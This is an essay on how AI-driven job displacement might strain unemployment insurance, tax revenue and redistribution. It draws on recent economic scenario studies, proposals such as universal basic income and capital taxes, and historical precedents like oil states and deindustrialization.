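Unemployment insurance replaces a wage, so it does little for someone who has never earned one. American states generally require claimants to have earned a minimum amount over roughly the past year and to have lost their job through no fault of their own. Those who qualify typically get about half their old wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026).

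Suppose a graduate spends nine months applying for analyst jobs that would have paid $1,200 a week. Without past earnings, the graduate gets no unemployment benefit. If the graduate instead takes a café job at $500 a week and loses it two years later, the benefit is about $250 a week, because it is based on the café wage rather than the analyst wage the graduate never earned. Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who move to a worse-paid job, doesn't help either, because the graduate has no earlier wage to compare with. Some countries do better. Denmark, for example, lets new graduates who join an unemployment fund claim a reduced benefit.

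In earlier waves, spending rose without new laws because displaced workers claimed benefits they were already entitled to. Young people who were never hired are entitled to less, so spending will rise less automatically, and a government that does nothing would provide less help than governments did when factories closed. Young people also vote less than pensioners, and an applicant who is repeatedly rejected cannot prove that AI took any of those jobs. Their parents may lobby more effectively, though I know of no clear precedent in the earlier waves.

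### How fast jobs might go

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic. It assigns no probabilities to its three scenarios. The table combines its results with figures from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
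|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks for which firms use AI | 4% | 12% | nearly a third |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Unemployment | almost unchanged | 4.6% | nearly 12% |

In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five workers in office and professional occupations is unemployed, and wages there are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in all other occupations are 34% higher, because a richer economy still needs builders and electricians. The model assumes there is no rapid progress in robotics, which could remove that advantage. It also leaves out politics and the possibility that unemployed people spend less, causing others to lose their jobs.

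Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Legislatures have rarely acted that quickly except in emergencies. At the pace Iversen and Cusack estimated, transfers would close only about a quarter of the gap to their new long-run level in the four years after a shock.

Slow displacement is easier on workers, since older people can retire and younger ones can train for something else, but it is also easier for politicians to ignore. Dynan and colleagues expect AI to affect occupations across the whole country, unlike Chinese imports, which hit particular places. That makes a collapse in local tax revenue less likely, but it means few members of Congress will represent a district where displaced workers are a large group.

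### Taxing wages and capital

Many countries pay for social protection mostly out of labour income, as Hyee notes in *Technological change and the labour market*, a chapter for the OECD. Korinek and Lockwood warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that this revenue may shrink just when people most need redistribution.

Suppose wages are 60% of national income and the government taxes them at 30%. The other 40% goes to owners of capital, who pay 15%.

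1. Revenue is 0.60 × 30% + 0.40 × 15%, or 24% of national income.
2. AI then lowers the wage share to 40%. Revenue becomes 0.40 × 30% + 0.60 × 15%, or 21%.
3. Meanwhile the share of people claiming benefits doubles from 5% to 10%. If each receives 40% of income per head, spending on them rises from 2% to 4% of national income.

The budget is now worse by 5% of national income. Raising the tax on capital from 15% to 20% would restore the lost revenue, and a rate of about 23% would also pay for the new claimants. These rates are possible, but they are hard to collect from people who can move their money and hire lobbyists.

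Tax revenue can rise even as the wage share falls, if AI raises national income enough. In the extreme scenario, the wage share falls from 60% to 45%, but national income is 32% higher than it would be without AI. At the tax rates in the example, revenue falls from 24% to 21.75% of income, but each $100 of income without AI becomes $132, so the government collects $28.70 instead of $24. If unemployment rises by 8% of the labour force, or roughly 4% of the population, paying each of those people 40% of income per head costs about $2.10, less than half of the extra $4.70 in revenue.

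Dynan and colleagues reach a similar result for the US federal budget over 30 years. In their most disruptive scenario, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster, unemployment ends up 2 percentage points higher, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of households. They estimate that the government would collect only about 15% of that income, compared with 25.9% if the same households received it in the usual mix of wages and profits. Federal debt would still end up lower than currently projected, by 49% of GDP, or by 94% of GDP at the higher tax rate.

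However, much of this improvement assumes that the government lets spending on benefits and services grow more slowly than the economy. In the mildest scenario, debt falls by 39% of GDP, and slower spending growth accounts for 30 points of that. Existing pensions, for example, rise with prices, not with other people's incomes. Economic growth could therefore pay for keeping displaced workers at today's living standards, but Congress would have to raise taxes or spend the savings to let them share in the new wealth.

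### Which remedies would work

Economists have begun to compare ways of sharing the gains from AI, and their conclusions depend heavily on who they assume will earn money from it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) assumes that AI software becomes plentiful while the machines it runs on stay scarce. If AI can do every essential task, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital. Taxes on wages then raise almost nothing. A "token tax" on the use of AI models could help for a while, but eventually it too would raise almost nothing.

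That leaves two main options in their model. A government can tax capital and pay out a universal basic income, or give everyone a share of the capital itself, which they call universal basic capital. A basic income leaves ownership concentrated, so the owners keep a reason to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than profits. Shares grow with profits automatically, but people must not be able to sell them, or ownership would soon become concentrated again. The model leaves out how people save and how firms compete, so it can be used to rank policies but not to estimate how large a payment would be.

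*Public Finance in the Age of AI* favours consumption taxes during the transition, when AI is replacing labour but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Later, if AI systems use a growing share of resources, taxing human consumption may no longer raise enough revenue.

A country that imports its AI has more trouble taxing the profits. Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country whose firms pay foreign AI companies licence fees worth about an eighth of national output. A British firm would deduct such a fee as a cost, so the profit would appear abroad, where British corporate and wealth taxes can't reach it. Token and robot taxes would largely miss it too. Britain could reach it with a levy on AI revenue earned in the country, or by taxing the fee as it leaves. Wossnig assumes that AI companies keep enough market power to charge these fees indefinitely,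 whereas Growiec and colleagues expect income from AI software to shrink as a share of the economy. If competition drives down the price of AI, this tax problem will be smaller than Wossnig's model suggests.

Other proposals aim to slow displacement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing firms automate more than is good even for their own profits, because displaced workers buy less. Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI does the same job for $30, so the firm saves $70. If other income replaces 30% of the lost wage, the worker's income falls by $70. If workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, the industry loses $35 in sales. With ten equal firms, the one that automates bears only $3.50 of this loss and its rivals bear $31.50. A tax of $31.50 would make that firm account for the whole loss.

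A basic income does not change this incentive, since people receive it whether or not the firm automates. By the model's logic, though, better unemployment benefits would reduce the loss in sales, because they replace more of the lost wages. The basic version assumes that firms produce no more with AI than without it and that their owners buy nothing from the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the problem remains when they relax these assumptions.

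Growiec and colleagues' doubts about taxing AI software do not settle whether to tax automation. A tax that succeeds in discouraging firms from replacing people may raise little money because fewer firms automate and owe it.

### Whether anyone would still need the displaced

English farmers supported winter relief because they needed labourers at harvest. Firms that have stopped hiring junior staff have no comparable reason to support benefits for them, but these firms may support public training. Dynan and colleagues point out that junior jobs also serve as apprenticeships, and that firms provide too few of them because trained people often leave for a competitor.

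AI companies are a more complicated case. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) describes sharing the gains widely as the central challenge. The company's CEO, Dario Amodei, has told billionaires that if they don't support a good version of progressive taxation, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". A similar fear of unrest helped produce Bismarck's insurance laws. But a company can easily endorse redistribution in general, so its position on a particular tax bill would be better evidence of its support.

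"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and several co-authors, makes a more pessimistic argument about governments. Governments depend on ordinary people to pay taxes, do the work, and serve as soldiers and police. This gives governments a reason to keep people healthy and educated, and lets people resist by striking or refusing to serve. If AI does the work and a few companies pay most of the taxes, a government loses much less by neglecting everyone else. This could happen without anyone seizing power, because each decision to replace people with AI may look sensible on its own.

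Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named a similar idea the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" of countries that live off oil. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that states dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. A government with oil money can afford a large security force and needs little tax from its citizens, which gives them less leverage to demand a say. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later followed countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for growing oil wealth to make them more authoritarian.

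Oil states can also be generous to their citizens. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and benefits. But citizens who cannot vote the government out have little means of defending such spending. Migrant workers, who do much of the labour in the Gulf states, get far less than citizens.

The most obvious reply to the pessimists is that people who lose their jobs can still vote, whereas most English labourers in 1834 could not. The closest precedent is the American South after the mechanical cotton picker arrived, and it supports both sides. Some local officials tried to drive out Black labourers, but many of those who moved north gained influence as voters.

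Strikes are a weaker defence, because workers such as accountants gain nothing by withholding work that AI can do. Electricians and the people who build data centres would gain bargaining power, at least until robots could replace them, but they might use it to raise their own wages rather than to defend the welfare state.

Pensioners keep generous benefits even though they don't work and can't strike. They vote in large numbers, and, as Dynan and colleagues note, Americans regard Social Security as something people have earned. This is good evidence against the claim that governments look after only those whose labour they need. The example is less reassuring for a 25-year-old who has never had a chance to earn benefits through work. Workers also defend pensions partly because they expect to draw one, and fewer people would have that reason if careers disappeared.

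Norway is the usual example of a democracy that handled resource wealth well. It taxes oil profits at 78%, saves the money in a public fund worth about $2 trillion, and has kept a generous welfare state. But Norway had universal suffrage, strong unions and a capable tax authority decades before it found oil in 1969. It also still depends on its workers, because oil provided money without replacing their labour. Norway's experience suggests that established democracies can share a windfall, but it can't show whether they would keep doing so for generations after most people had stopped working.

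The pessimistic argument therefore seems most convincing for countries with weak democratic institutions. Established democracies seem more likely to let benefits slowly lose value than to abandon them outright.

### If displacement is slow and partial

The record is most useful for the modest and substantial scenarios. In these scenarios, governments would probably rely on existing programmes, add training and perhaps subsidies for first jobs, and keep protecting pensions better than working-age benefits. Spending might rise a little even while the rules stayed strict.

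Deindustrialization was slow too, and it led to a much bigger expansion. But unions were stronger then, and many displaced workers had the contribution records that early retirement required. The main obstacle now is that the people who lose most are young, scattered and outside the insurance system, while most voters with jobs expect to keep them.

This prediction would look wrong if several countries opened unemployment benefits to people without a work record, or permanently lengthened them, while unemployment was still around 4 or 5%.

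### If professionals lose their jobs quickly

With unemployment near 12%, American politicians would almost certainly extend unemployment insurance, because the program already exists and workers don't have to prove that AI caused their lay-off. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress paid for up to 99 weeks of benefits in the states with the most unemployment. Professionals would also press for higher caps on weekly benefits. If the cap is $600, someone who earned $2,400 a week gets a quarter of their old wage, which may not cover the mortgage. Demands to tax or restrict AI would grow too, since more people in surveys already support that than support cash payments.

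Making the help permanent would be much harder. Congress let the 99-week extension expire at the end of 2013, and governments withdrew most pandemic payments once the emergency passed. If the lost jobs never came back, the cost would grow, and a later government might tighten the rules as Germany did in 2005. Electricians and care workers, whose wages rise by a third in the extreme scenario, could also object to paying for benefits to people who used to earn more than they did.

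If unemployment among professionals rose rapidly for a year and Congress left the usual 26-week limit on unemployment benefits in place, that would be clear evidence against this prediction.

### If AI does nearly all the work

No past wave of automation came close to eliminating most jobs, so any prediction is little more than an informed guess. It also assumes that people remain in control of AI, which Growiec and colleagues treat as an open question. Unemployment insurance would make no sense if hardly anyone had a job. Support would more likely be a basic income or a public share in capital, and governments might move toward this by steadily lowering the pension age.

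Guaranteed public jobs are a serious alternative to monthly payments for every adult. In a survey that Dynan and colleagues cite, 39% of Americans preferred the jobs if machines did almost all paid work, while 31% preferred the payments.

The cost would be large but not absurd. If wages disappeared, a 15% tax on capital income would raise 15% of national income, which is less than many countries now spend on social programmes. A 35% rate would fund a basic income of 20% of income per head, plus another 15% of national income for health care, schools and other services. If AI had also doubled income per head, that basic income would be worth 40% of today's income per head.

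The main obstacle is that people would have little bargaining power when asking for a large share of income from owners who no longer needed their work. In many countries, those owners would live abroad. A legal claim to part of the capital would be easier to win while workers still have some leverage, but governments have shown little sign yet of creating one.

Falling wages with no change in taxes on capital would be an early sign that this prediction is wrong. So would new laws that tied support to past contributions or job searches when few jobs were left.
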